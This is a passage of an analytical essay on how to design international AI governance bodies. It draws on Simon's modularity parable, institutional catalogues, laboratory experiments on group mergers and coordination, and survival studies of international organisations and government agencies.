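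Guey and colleagues also describe a more hostile practice related to forum shopping, in which dissatisfied states build a new institution to contest the rules of existing ones. Their example is WAICO, which China proposed in July 2025 and which would be based in Shanghai. They scored fifteen AI institutions and agreements by adding the emphasis each placed on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. The EU's AI Act scored −2 and WAICO +2. None of the eight Western and like-minded bodies made development a central aim, while six of the other seven did.

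These scores reflect the researchers' judgement, and nobody has checked whether other coders would agree. WAICO was also still a proposal in June 2026, with a host city and a statement of purpose but no specified budget or voting rules. But the pattern suggests that some bodies exist separately because their founders disagree about what AI governance is for, a disagreement that a merger would not remove.

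Kerry and colleagues defend overlapping bodies against the charge of duplication by describing them as natural experiments, some of which will succeed while others fail. They think a central body would risk being slowed by bureaucracy and by tension between the US and China. They compare AI governance to the internet, where many routes keep information moving when one fails, and note that a network's value may grow with the square of its connection points. But coordination costs can grow in much the same way, because the number of possible pairs does. The experiments are also useful only if someone compares the results and others are willing to copy what worked.

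According to the Belfer Center, a Harvard research centre, Keohane and Victor made their support for a regime complex conditional on six standards: coherence, effectiveness, determinacy (clear rules), sustainability, accountability and epistemic quality (sound use of knowledge). The climate arrangements did not meet these standards, and they saw little reason to expect emissions to fall fast enough to keep warming below two degrees. A system of many bodies may be inadequate even if it is the best arrangement available.

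Overlapping institutions may not govern military AI. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that they do govern commercial AI, but that rival blocs develop strategic AI largely outside them. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) defends networked governance by citing Elinor Ostrom's studies of water and fisheries, where public bodies and private users managed resources without a single controller. But in her best-known successful cases, neighbours could see what others were taking, whereas rival governments cannot easily see inside each other's AI laboratories.

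### Simon's watchmakers

Supporters of modular design hope to keep the specialisation of separate bodies while avoiding most of the conflicts between them. The idea owes much to *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962), which explains it with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Both made watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers' phone calls kept interrupting them. Whenever Tempus put down an unfinished watch, it fell apart and he had to start again. Hora built stable units of ten parts, joined ten of these into a larger unit, and joined ten larger units into a watch. When he was interrupted, he lost only his work on the current unit.

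Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Tempus completes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row undisturbed, which happens in about 44 of every million attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). Hora has to complete 111 units (100 small, 10 larger and the watch itself), but about nine attempts in ten succeed (0.99¹⁰). Simon estimated their relative speed from three ratios:

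- Hora makes 111 times as many assemblies per watch.
- Tempus loses about 20 times as much work per interruption, roughly 100 parts against 5.
- Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly.

Multiplying 1/111 by 20 and by 20,000 gives about 3,600, which Simon rounded to 4,000. An exact calculation gives about 2,000. Simon's estimate is higher because it counts five parts for each of Hora's attempts, although most attempts use all ten. Simon warned against taking the number seriously when he applied the story to biological evolution, and it deserves even less weight when applied to institutions.

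The story does help explain why negotiators might break a large agreement into parts. An election or a budget cut can interrupt talks just as a telephone call interrupted the watchmakers. Governments negotiating one comprehensive AI treaty may then end up with nothing, whereas a separate treaty on incident reporting, once agreed, can survive the failure of talks on inspections. Cihon and colleagues cite a proposal to split the rules for autonomous weapons into separate treaties on testing, liability and limits on use, so that powerful states could ratify at least some of them. But each part has to be useful by itself. A treaty that sets penalties for failing a test is of little use if the treaty that creates the test never comes into force.

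Simon's more general idea is near-decomposability. A system is nearly decomposable when the interactions among its parts are weak but not negligible, according to *The Architecture of Complexity*, a set of University of Colorado course notes on his paper. Most interactions take place inside the parts, so someone can usually repair or study one part without dealing with the whole system.

Governments can improve a group of AI bodies faster if they can judge each one separately, which they cannot do if every success or failure depends on all the bodies together. Opening a safe is a similar problem. If a safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, a thief trying combinations at random would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average. If a fault makes each dial click at the correct setting, the thief can solve the dials one at a time in about 500 attempts.

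Simon identified the parts of a social system by looking at who interacts with whom, because in his view formal hierarchies exist "only on paper". By this standard, dividing AI governance by application may work badly. Cihon and colleagues point out that rules on computing power or data would affect almost every use of AI. The line between civilian and military AI is also unstable. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense clashed with the AI company Anthropic over military uses of Claude, a general-purpose model. Separate civilian and military councils would both have had an interest in that dispute. Dividing the work by function looks more promising, since a testing body can send the same kind of result to a hospital regulator and a bank regulator.

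### Modular politics

One group of researchers has tried to build governance for online communities out of interchangeable parts. Schneider's *Constitutional agents for online governance* describes the problem they wanted to solve, which is that whoever runs a community's server usually holds nearly all the power. In their approach, called "modular politics", a software platform holds the administrator's powers and members decide how to use them by adding modules. For example, a community can attach a referendum module to the administrator's rights so that members can vote to remove the administrator. Another module can require randomly chosen members to approve new policies.

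Communities can also combine modules. *Institutions under composition* (Tan, 2022) sketches a social media community in which a digital jury decides what to remove. In another example, one module of an open-source software project sets the rules for accepting code changes, while modules for elections, random selection and judicial decisions determine who writes those rules.

Schneider, who helped develop the idea, now has doubts about it. He found it hard to build and admits that the strategy "has not caught fire". Decidim, a platform for involving residents in city decisions, depends on governments being willing to give up some power. Groups using Aragon, a platform for organisations that run on blockchains, have often suffered from hacking and members who exploited the rules. Schneider is now considering a different approach, in which a community writes a constitution in ordinary language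 and an AI agent carries it out.

These experiments probably overstate the case for a modular system among governments. When an online referendum removes an administrator, the platform can cancel that person's access immediately. International bodies have no equivalent platform. If a testing body finds that a model is dangerous, a separate government still has to act, and it may refuse.

### Functions that fit together and functions that conflict

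LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 catalogue by Maas and Villalobos, sorts 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven models. The table gives each model's function, a familiar example and one of the doubts about an AI version.

| Model | Function | Existing example | Doubt about an AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Assesses research without prescribing policy | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Experts disagree about some risks, and researchers often cannot get the data |
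| Political consensus | Helps states agree on aims and norms | G20 | A wide membership may agree only on weak norms |
| Policy coordination | Aligns national rules and may certify compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization | It may update its standards too slowly |
| Enforcement | Monitors and restricts dangerous activities | IAEA | Inspectors cannot safeguard AI systems as they do nuclear material |
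| Emergency response | Gives warnings and coordinates responses | Financial Stability Board | Responses may come too late |
| Joint research | Pools money, staff and equipment | CERN, the European physics laboratory | It may draw safety researchers away from AI companies |
| Sharing benefits | Gives poorer countries access to a technology | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | It may spread dangerous capabilities |

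LawAI suggests several ways to combine functions in one body, as ideas for further research. A regulator could also monitor compliance, since inspectors see where the rules fail. A research consortium could run joint projects, produce scientific assessments and share the benefits of its work. A body that controls exports could also decide who gets access to a restricted technology. Nobody has tested these combinations on AI.

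Promotion and policing are harder to combine. The IAEA encourages peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. Staff who want a technology to spread may be reluctant to report problems that would slow it down. The US Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because critics thought one agency should not both promote and regulate nuclear power.

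Yet combining promotion and inspection in one body can also persuade states to join. Stafford and Trager, whose work the catalogue summarises, propose a bargain in which the leading AI countries share technology or wealth and the others agree not to race them. If a separate body handed out the benefits without conditions, states would have less reason to accept the limits. As a compromise, separate bodies could handle promotion and inspection, with a treaty making access to the first conditional on cooperation with the second. But both bodies would then depend on that link.

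Two other combinations look risky. The catalogue suggests joining scientific and political consensus-building in one forum, but governments might then press the scientists to soften politically embarrassing findings. Another proposal would create a single facility for the most advanced AI and ban similar work elsewhere, so no outside laboratory would have comparable experience to check its safety claims.

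Several proposals split up the functions of AI governance. Ho and others sketch four bodies, one each to assess the science, set and monitor standards, widen access to AI, and research safety. Whitfield proposes a framework convention with an inspection authority, a parliamentary assembly and a scientific panel. Cihon and colleagues also thought a modular framework organisation might be desirable. How well such designs work depends largely on what the bodies need from one another.

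### Removing a testing body

In LawAI's summary, a scheme proposed by Trager and others would have an international organisation certify that each jurisdiction met agreed standards of AI oversight. Jurisdictions would face trade barriers if they lacked a certificate or if their supply chains included AI from uncertified places.

Suppose the certifier in such a scheme relies on one testing body, and 60 jurisdictions hold one-year certificates, with five due for renewal each month. The testing body loses its funding and closes. The certifier still has its staff and legal powers but no new test results on which to base renewals. After one month, five certificates have lapsed, although oversight there may be as good as before. If a replacement takes nine months to set up, 45 of the 60 will have lapsed by then. Importing countries can enforce the barriers and block a lot of harmless trade, or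 suspend them and admit products that nobody has checked.

Hiring another tester may not solve the problem quickly. If the certifier's founding treaty names the old tester, the parties have to amend the treaty. The new tester must negotiate access to companies' models and recruit engineers. Its scores may not be comparable with the old tester's, so a pass mark of 70 on the old test may be far too strict or too lenient on the new one. If a company challenges an earlier decision in court, the certifier may struggle to explain results produced by people who have since left.

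Kerry and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act relies on technical standards for assessing whether AI systems meet its requirements. The European Commission has asked a separate standards organisation to write some of these standards. A delay in writing them can leave companies and regulators without an agreed way to check compliance, even when the regulators are working normally.

Suppose that approving a model depends on a standards body, a tester and a regulator, and that each does its job properly in nine years out of ten. If their failures are independent, all three do their jobs properly in about 73% of years (0.9³). Adding another body that must approve the model lowers this figure, whereas adding overlap, such as a second tester that can replace the first, raises it.

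A modular system therefore works only if its links are few and stable and the most important ones have spare capacity. In the example, the treaty could require results from any accredited tester instead of naming one. Certificates could stay valid for an extra year if the tester closed, which would cover the nine-month gap. The tester could deposit its methods and records with another body, and a second tester could do a small share of the work to be ready to take over.

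These precautions cost money, and a stable link between bodies can become outdated. If the testing body must always report the same five scores, the regulator can easily accept a replacement tester, but both may miss a risk that the scores do not measure. Regular reviews of the list of risks would help as long as new risks fitted the old report format. Otherwise, governments would have to change the tester, the certifier and the treaty together, and the modular design would save them little.

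## Laboratory experiments on merging and enlarging groups

Researchers can merge small groups of students at random and compare them with groups that stay separate, which they can't do with AI councils. This lets them separate the effect of a merger from the effects of the budget cuts and changes of government that often come with one. Other experimenters have enlarged groups step by step or let people move between groups with different rules.

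### Merging groups with different shorthand

Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, had students at two US universities work in pairs called "firms". Both members of a pair had the same 16 pictures of offices. In each round, the experimenter pointed out to one member, the "manager", eight of the pictures in a certain order. The manager described them so that the other member, the "employee", could pick them out in the same order. The two swapped roles every round, and each earned a dollar minus a third of a cent for every second they took.

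The pictures were similar, so the pairs needed long descriptions at first. One pair began by describing a picture in several sentences about two men, a woman and some charts on computer screens, and ended up just saying "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling". As the pairs developed their shorthand, the average time per round fell from 249 seconds in the first round to 48 in the twentieth.

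Weber and Camerer then picked one pair at random to take over another. One member of the acquiring pair became the permanent manager and the other stayed on as an employee. A member of the acquired pair joined them as a second employee, and the fourth person dropped out. The three did the same task for ten more rounds.

The average time to complete the task rose from 52 seconds for the pairs just before they merged to 130 seconds in the first round after the merger. It was 111 seconds over the first five merged rounds and 61 over the last five. All 11 merged groups were slower at first. Even the employee who already knew the manager's shorthand slowed down, because the manager had to stop and explain it to the newcomer. Five groups that had three members from the start learned the task as fast as the pairs did, so the larger group size did not cause the slowdown.

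A merged group did the work of two pairs with three people instead of four. If wages were the only cost, the merger would break even at 69 seconds a round, which the merged groups reached from the sixth round onwards. By this measure, the merger caused a temporary loss and then paid off. Ten rounds were too few to tell whether the merged groups would ever have become as fast as the pairs.

Before the merger, participants guessed how long the merged group would take. They could see both pairs' past times and could earn up to $10 for an accurate guess. The pairs had been taking 52 seconds, and the average guess for the merged group was 69. The actual average over the ten rounds was 86, so the merger added 34 seconds rather than the expected 17. Of the 43 guesses, 33 were too optimistic, even though all the participants had just experienced how slow it was to develop a shorthand from scratch.

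Participants also tended to blame each other. On average, acquired employees rated their old manager's ability at 6.7 out of 9 and their new manager's at 4.8. Employees of the acquiring firm accepted that the newcomer had a harder job, but still rated them less able than the manager they knew.

Feiler and Camerer (2010), in *Code Creation in Endogenous Merger Experiments*, let people choose whether to merge. Participants bid the extra payment they would want for joining a merged group, and the two lowest bidders joined it. The bids as a whole reflected the cost of the merger fairly accurately, but the people who joined were too optimistic. If the same thing happens in government, the officials who volunteer to run a merger will tend to be those who most underestimate its cost, so it would help a minister to get a second estimate from someone who does not want to run it.

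### When the lowest effort decides the result

Members of a group can want the same thing and still fail to achieve it because none of them is sure what the others will do. Economists study this with the lowest-effort game, also called the minimum-effort or weak-link game. Each player privately chooses an effort level from 1 to 7. A player's payoff rises with the lowest level anyone chooses and falls with the player's own level. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, set each player's payoff in dollars at 0.20 + 0.20 × (lowest level) − 0.10 × (own level). The table shows some of these payoffs.

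| Own number | Lowest is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $0.90 | $0.30 | −$0.30 |
| 4 | – | $0.60 | $0.00 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.30 |

Everyone earns the most when all players choose 7, and nobody can then gain by choosing a lower number. But if even one player chooses 1, everyone who chose 7 loses thirty cents, whereas choosing 1 always earns thirty cents.

If 1 and 7 were the only options, choosing 7 would be the better bet if there were at least an even chance that everybody else would choose it too. A player in a pair would need to be only 50% sure of the other person, but a player in a group of 12 would need to be about 94% sure of each of the other eleven, if they choose independently (0.94¹¹ is about 0.5).

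Earlier experimental results fit this reasoning. By the fifth round, the lowest number chosen was 7 in 86% of 37 pairs, but in only 18% of 27 groups of three and in none of the 24 groups with six or more members. In all 14 groups with at least eight members, somebody was choosing 1.

Weber tested whether a large group could do better if it started small. In five sessions, 12 students played together from the start. In another 12 sessions, two students began and the rest joined later, nearly always one at a time, on a schedule that everybody knew. In nine of these sessions, the newcomers had watched from the same room and knew the lowest number in every earlier round. In the other three, they had waited in another room and knew none of the results. The next table shows the lowest number in each group's fourth round with all 12 members.

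| How the group reached 12 members | Sessions | Lowest number in each session |
|---|---|---|
| Started with 12 | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 |
| Grew from two; newcomers knew the history | 9 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 |
| Grew from two; newcomers did not know it | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |

The group in the first row that was still at 4 later fell to 1 as well. By contrast, three of the groups with informed newcomers reached 12 members with everyone still choosing 7, though one had slipped to 4 by the round in the table. Slow growth does not always work, since four of the nine groups ended up at 1. The statistical evidence is fairly weak. If each session counts as one observation, a difference this large between the first two rows would arise by chance about one time in ten.

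Newcomers' knowledge of the group's history seems to matter a lot. All three groups with uninformed newcomers had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members, and in each, at least six of the ten newcomers chose less than 7 on their first turn. A newcomer who has not seen the others choose 7 has to guess what they will do, and the existing members have to guess what the newcomer will expect. However, there were only three of these sessions, and Weber added them only after reviewers suggested it.

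Growth was risky even when newcomers were informed. Across the growing groups, 24 of the 34 falls in the lowest number happened just as somebody joined. One group came to expect a fall of one with every new member, and several players lowered their numbers in advance. In a related experiment, Weber let four participants decide how fast their groups would grow. All four expanded their groups too fast, and the lowest number dropped. Two of them started again, added members more slowly, and reached 12 members with lowest numbers of 6 and 7.

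Later experimenters found other ways to keep effort high. In *Maintaining Efficiency while Integrating Entrants from Lower Performing Groups*, Salmon and Weber (2017) let people move from a badly coordinated group into a well-coordinated one. Admitting only one person per round kept effort high, as did an entry exam. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel let players refuse to interact with others, and effort stayed at the maximum even among 24 people.

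Groups may also merge successfully when they choose to. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) changed the game so that larger groups could earn more, and let players leave or merge their groups. Most communities ended up with large, high-effort groups. These grew around small founding groups whose members apparently trusted each other not to panic when somebody chose a low number.

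### Moving to a group that can punish

In the lowest-effort game, nobody gains by slacking while everyone else works hard, but in international bodies a state can often enjoy the results of a shared project without paying for it. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes in detail an experiment on this problem that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach published in 2006. In the experiment, 84 students at the University of Erfurt played 30 rounds in seven sets of 12.

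At the start of each round, every student chose between a community with sanctions and one without. Each then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into the community's common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the members. In a community of ten, a member got back only 0.16 tokens for each token contributed, so each member earned the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others did. But if everyone contributed everything, everyone earned more than if no one had contributed.

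Everyone then received another 20 tokens. Members of the community with sanctions saw what the others had given and could spend these tokens on rewarding or punishing them. Each token spent on a reward gave another member one token, and each token spent on a punishment took three from another member. If nobody used sanctions, a student in either community earned 52 tokens a round when everybody gave everything and 40 when nobody gave anything.

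Only 37% of students chose the community with sanctions in the first round. They gave more than the others (12.7 tokens on average, against 7.3) but earned less (38.1 against 44.4), because punishment took tokens from both the punisher and the punished. About 13% of all students gave generously and punished people who did not. From the fifth round, generous members of the community with sanctions earned more than people in the other community who gave little or nothing, and students moved to the one with sanctions. By the last round, 93% of students were there, giving 19.4 of their 20 tokens on average, while contributions in the other community had collapsed.

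About 80% of people who moved to the community with sanctions increased their contributions at once, and 27% went from giving nothing to giving everything. Most also started punishing others straight away, although they would have earned more by leaving the punishment to others.

In follow-up experiments, a community that could only punish did as well as one that could also reward, but a community that could only reward did poorly. Students who had read the results of earlier sessions were more willing to join the community with punishment and wasted less on punishment once there. As in Weber's experiment, knowing what had happened before helped newcomers.

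Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the original experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. They set the criteria for success in advance. In the last round, at least 75% of participants had to choose sanctions, significantly more than half of the sets of 12 had to have a majority choosing them, and contributions and earnings had to be significantly higher with sanctions than without. Bologna, Nuremberg, Utrecht, Valencia and Zurich met all the criteria. In Oxford only 64% chose sanctions, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the difference in earnings was not statistically significant.

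The early reluctance to accept sanctions did not reappear. Between 53% and 69% of participants in each city chose the community with sanctions in the first round, so the Erfurt students may have been unusually wary. Members of that community again earned less in the first round in all seven cities. The pandemic forced the team to cancel sessions in New York, Santiago and Abu Dhabi, and the researchers warn against assuming the same results in places with different cultural traditions.

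### From students to councils

Two AI testing teams could easily have the same problem as the merged pairs. One might call a model "high risk" if it could help an expert to build a weapon, the other only if it could help a beginner, and they might not notice the difference until they had to write a joint report. A council that plans a merger should expect work to slow down for a while, and should probably distrust its first estimate of the slowdown. A consultant told Weber and Camerer that he got merging firms to work together on a new task, so that neither side could fall back on its old habits. Weber and Camerer did not test this, but two councils could try it with little effort before deciding to merge.

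The experiment cannot be used to estimate how large the losses from a real merger would be, and studies of actual government mergers are a better guide. The merged groups worked together for about a quarter of an hour, and being slow cost each person roughly twenty cents a round at first. Weber and Camerer expect real organisations to have more trouble, because their cultures involve much more than names for pictures. But real organisations also have years to adjust, and their staff can meet to agree on terms.

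Weber's results matter most for tasks in which one careless member can spoil everyone's work. If several countries hold copies of a dangerous AI model, for example, a thief needs only one with poor security. A body that sets security rules for them might start with a few careful members, let candidates attend as observers, and show them the record of compliance before they join. A scientific panel needs this less, since it can write a good report even if some members do little. But a body that grew by one country a year would leave most of the world waiting decades to join.

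The experiments on sanctions are the hardest to apply to governments. The students all had the same number of tokens, could change communities every round at no cost, and never learned who had punished them. A government usually knows who has imposed sanctions on it and can retaliate. It may also be far more powerful than the country that punished it, in which case the sanctions could easily hurt that country more than their target.

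## Statistical studies of how long public bodies last

Some public bodies last for more than a century, whereas the groups in experiments last an hour or two. To study public bodies, researchers list those of a certain type, record when each began and ended, and look for features that the long-lived ones share. Because researchers cannot assign those features at random, they can show which bodies lasted more easily than they can explain why.

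### How survival analysis works

Most of these researchers use survival analysis, which medical researchers also use to study how long patients live. Its central measure is the hazard rate, the chance that a body will end in a given year if it still exists at the start of that year. The table tracks 100 imaginary councils that all begin work on the same day.

| Year | Councils at the start | Councils that end | Hazard rate | Share of the original 100 left |
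|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 90 | 18 | 20% | 72% |
| 3 | 72 | 18 | 25% | 54% |
| 4 | 54 | 9 | 17% | 45% |
| 5 | 45 | 5 | 11% | 40% |

Eighteen councils end in both the second and the third year, but the hazard rises from 20% to 25% because fewer councils are left.

Of the original 100 councils, 40 still exist after five years, and nobody knows how long they will last. Statisticians call these cases "censored". Leaving them out would understate how long councils last. The 60 that ended lasted less than three years on average, but more than half of the original 100 were still running after three years.

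The studies below mostly use the Cox model to compare different kinds of body. It estimates how much a feature multiplies the hazard when the other measured features stay the same. If the multiplier for councils created by statute is 0.5, they are half as likely to end in a given year as otherwise similar councils of the same age.

### How international organisations end

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ended, at an average age of 23 years. The table shows how most of them ended.

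| Type of ending | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Succession: a new organisation takes over some or all of the work | 61 | The League of Nations, succeeded by the United Nations |
| Dissolution: the members agree to end it | 58 | The Warsaw Pact |
| Desuetude: it shows no activity for more than ten years | 48 | The Conference of Independent African States |
| Merger or absorption | 40 | Two European space organisations that became the European Space Agency |
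| Expiry: its founding treaty runs out | 4 | The European Coal and Steel Community |

Another organisation formally took over from nearly half of the 39% that ended. If we count these as continuing, the share that ended falls to about a fifth.

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, did separate these cases. They studied 150 organisations between 1815 and 2014, most of them drawn at random from a similar list, with a few prominent ones added. Of these, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced by a new organisation and 9 had joined an existing one. Together these make up 41% of the sample, close to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's figure, but the 36 deaths alone make up only 24%. The two studies' findings are fairly similar and differ mainly in whether replacements and mergers count as deaths.

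Debre and Dijkstra also estimate that half of all organisations last about 65 years or more. The average lifespan of organisations that have ended is lower, at 23 years, because it leaves out all those that still exist.

Organisations tend to end in waves. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 29% of existing organisations ended in the 1940s and 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War, but only 5% in the 1980s. Young organisations are especially at risk. About half of the 218 that ended did so within twenty years of their founding, and the risk seems to level off at around fifty years.

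Her figures leave out bodies that other international organisations create, such as the UN's scientific panel on AI. She cites Shanks and colleagues, who found that such bodies ended at a significantly higher rate between 1981 and 1992 than organisations that states had founded directly. The 39% may therefore be too optimistic an estimate of survival for many international AI bodies.

### Do large secretariats help?

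Debre and Dijkstra found that secretariat size was the best predictor of survival. In their main model, which covers 1945 to 2014, organisations with more than 50 permanent staff had about a ninth of the hazard of death of smaller ones. This estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of a fiftieth to three fifths. Only four large organisations in the whole sample had died, and three of those deaths followed the rearmament of Germany, the Second World War and the end of the Cold War.

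Staff can help an organisation survive by finding compromises between its members or new sources of money. When the US announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency persuaded other states to give more. But governments may also give more staff to organisations they already want to keep. Debre and Dijkstra do not try to settle which explanation is right. If the second is right, hiring more people would do little to protect an AI body that its members no longer wanted.

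They also had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the other 50 had ended. When they found no sign of a large staff in the literature, they classed the organisation as small. This could exaggerate the effect, because a large organisation that ended long ago may have left few records. They did check older yearbooks and found only two organisations whose staff had shrunk, so few large organisations are likely to have looked small only because they were already declining.

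### Do flexible rules help?

According to the theory of rational design, flexible rules should help an organisation cope with surprises. Debre and Dijkstra tested this by measuring flexibility according to whether founding treaties let members withdraw, left the mandate imprecise, allowed amendments or set an end date, and permitted majority voting. Overall, flexible organisations were no less likely to die or be replaced than less flexible ones.

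Majority voting was a partial exception. Organisations that used it had a high risk of dying in their first years, but after about a decade they were less likely to die than organisations that decided by consensus. Of the 60 organisations with majority voting, 12 died, after an average of 15 years.

This is weaker evidence against flexibility than it looks. About three quarters of the treaties had amendment clauses, and a similar share had rules on withdrawal, which left few organisations without them for comparison. Debre and Dijkstra also put sunset clauses and amendment procedures in one category, although only a sunset clause can end an organisation by default. And they looked only at written rules, whereas members often adapt an organisation informally.

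They did find that organisations with strong institutions, such as procedures for settling disputes, were less likely to be replaced. Members whose votes at the UN diverged were more likely to replace their organisation. These results rest on 16 replacements, which is very few for a model with about a dozen variables.

### Do broad mandates and wide membership help?

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni concludes that organisations with broad mandates survive better because they can move on to other work when one task disappears. Her estimates support this only weakly. General-purpose organisations had less than half the hazard of death of economic ones, but the difference was only marginally significant, and it was not significant when she stopped counting successions and mergers as deaths. She also measured how many issues each organisation covers, and those that covered more issues, if anything, survived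 less well. Debre and Dijkstra found signs that organisations with a specific task become more vulnerable as they age, but the effect was significant in only one of their models.

There is better evidence that technical work helps a body last. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's study, technical and scientific organisations had about a 40% lower risk of ending at any given time than economic ones. Of the organisations that existed before the First World War, 17 of the 19 technical and scientific ones survived it, compared with four of the ten economic ones and neither of the two security ones. Many of those 17 set standards for things like postal rates and radio communication, which were useful to everyone and caused few political quarrels. An AI standards body might have the same advantage, but a body that inspected military AI probably would not.

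Organisations with more members also lasted longer. Large groups coordinated badly in the lowest-effort game, but an organisation that is slow to agree can still be hard to end. A global organisation can remain useful to some of its members when a crisis hits one region. Part of the correlation, though, may arise because an organisation's success affects its membership. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used the number of members at the end of an organisation's life, and failing organisations lose members while successful ones attract them.

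The size of the advantage is also unclear. In her model, European organisations have about seven times the hazard of global ones, but in the raw figures 41% of regional organisations had ended, compared with 28% of global ones. The model includes a separate variable for who can join. Its effect is hard to separate from the effect of being global or regional, because most global organisations are open to every state and regional ones are not.

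### Wars and withdrawals

The two studies differ on the effect of outside events. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's follow-up, *What Kills International Organizations*, covers 1815 to 2016 and finds that outside shocks are a leading reason that international organisations end. Debre and Dijkstra find no significant effect of wars between members, economic decline or shifts in power. But most of their models begin in 1945, because they use UN votes to measure disagreement between members, and so exclude both world wars, when many organisations ended.

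*The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies 21 major organisations that have died since 1815, although major ones die at a considerably lower rate than minor ones. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly* finds that losing one member state may make no difference to an organisation's survival, but losing several raises the risk of death. When the dominant state in a region leaves, the remaining members sometimes strengthen the organisation through reforms. An AI body might therefore survive the loss of its most powerful member, though it would probably cover fewer of the important AI systems.

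### Dormant organisations

An organisation can exist for decades without achieving much. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African economic organisation, stopped meeting in 1994 when Libya refused to take over its presidency, and did not meet in full again until 2012. A researcher who counted organisations as dead after ten years of inactivity might have had to reclassify the union as active.

Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie*, tried to measure this problem. She studied 70 organisations that promoted free trade among their members between 1948 and 2013, and put each one into one of three categories for every year:

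- alive: it met at least once, and its members traded with each other at least as much as expected
- zombie: it was active, but its members traded less than expected
- dead: the *Yearbook of International Organizations* did not list it or described it as inactive

She estimated expected trade with a gravity model, which predicts how much two countries will trade from the size of their economies, the distance between them and links such as a common language. She classed about 52% of her yearly observations as alive, 38% as zombies and 10% as dead. These percentages count observations, so they do not mean that 38% of the organisations were permanently stagnant.

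Gray's labels can also be confusing. Many of her "dead" organisations still exist in law, and most people would call them dormant. Her "zombies" may hold regular meetings. An organisation can become a zombie because its members have bad roads or are at war, or because it has found something else to do. For example, the Economic Community of West African States achieved little on trade in its first fifteen years, but later built what many consider the most effective peacekeeping system in Africa.

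Gray found that organisations were more likely to be alive if their staff could act independently and their headquarters was in an attractive city. She measured attractiveness by the extra "hardship" pay that the US State Department gives its employees there. For example, the Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was relatively prosperous. As crime and poverty in the city worsened, the secretariat struggled to fill senior posts. By 2007, hardship pay for Georgetown was 25%.

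This fits Debre and Dijkstra's finding that secretariats matter, but it has a similar problem. Governments may give more independence to the staff of an organisation that is already doing well. Cities with high hardship pay also tend to be in poor regions, where trade faces many other obstacles. Gray allowed for the size of members' economies and checked for differences between regions, which reduces but does not remove this problem.

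Trade figures are no use for judging an AI council. In a 2026 policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray proposes a method that would be easier to apply. It compares an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record and sorts organisations into four states: life, stagnation, change, and decline or death. The extra category, change, covers organisations that have moved on to different work. But a council can hold as many meetings as before and still have no influence, so an assessment would also need to check whether anyone used its advice.

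### Are government agencies immortal?

Political scientists have argued for fifty years about how often national agencies end. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman found that 85% of the US federal agencies he studied from 1923 still existed in 1973. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) found that most of the agencies he studied, which were created between 1946 and 1997, had ended by 1997. His article gives the share as 62%, but he counted 251 endings among 426 agencies, which is 59%. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59%.

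| | Kaufman | Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies studied | Those inside executive departments in 1923 | Those created from 1946 to 1997, inside or outside departments |
| Share that ended | 27 of 175 (15%) | 251 of 426 (59%) |
| Average time each could be observed | Up to 50 years | About 15 years |
| Average hazard per year | About 0.3% | About 3.9% |

The percentages understate the gap, because Lewis's agencies had much less time in which to end. With a constant hazard of 3.9% a year, only about 14% of them would last fifty years.

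Part of the difference comes from the samples. Kaufman compared a list of agencies from 1923 with one from 1973, so he missed every agency that was created and closed between those years. His 1923 list also left out agencies that had already failed, so many of the agencies on it had survived their riskiest years. Lewis adds that agencies inside executive departments may be safer than independent ones.

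The rest of the dispute comes from how an ending is defined. Libgober (2020), in *Agency Failure and Individual Accountability*, considers this the main difficulty in settling it. If an agency loses its legal identity but its staff keep doing the same work elsewhere, Kaufman's approach tends to treat it as continuing, while Lewis's tends to treat it as ended.

Lewis did not count an agency as ended if it only changed its name or moved whole into a larger agency. He did count it if its name, location and functions all changed, even if most of its staff carried on. He therefore treats two scientific agencies in the Interior Department, the Bureau of Mines and the National Biological Service, as terminated. Congress eliminated the Bureau of Mines in 1995 along with most of its functions. The National Biological Service was absorbed into the US Geological Survey, which took on most of its people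 and functions.

By his rule, the UK's AI Safety Institute did not end when it became the AI Security Institute, because it stayed in the same department. Under a stricter rule about changes of mandate, it might count as having ended. Anyone measuring how often AI bodies close has to choose between such rules, and there are so few bodies that the way a handful of renamings are counted could change the answer a lot.

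### What makes agencies end

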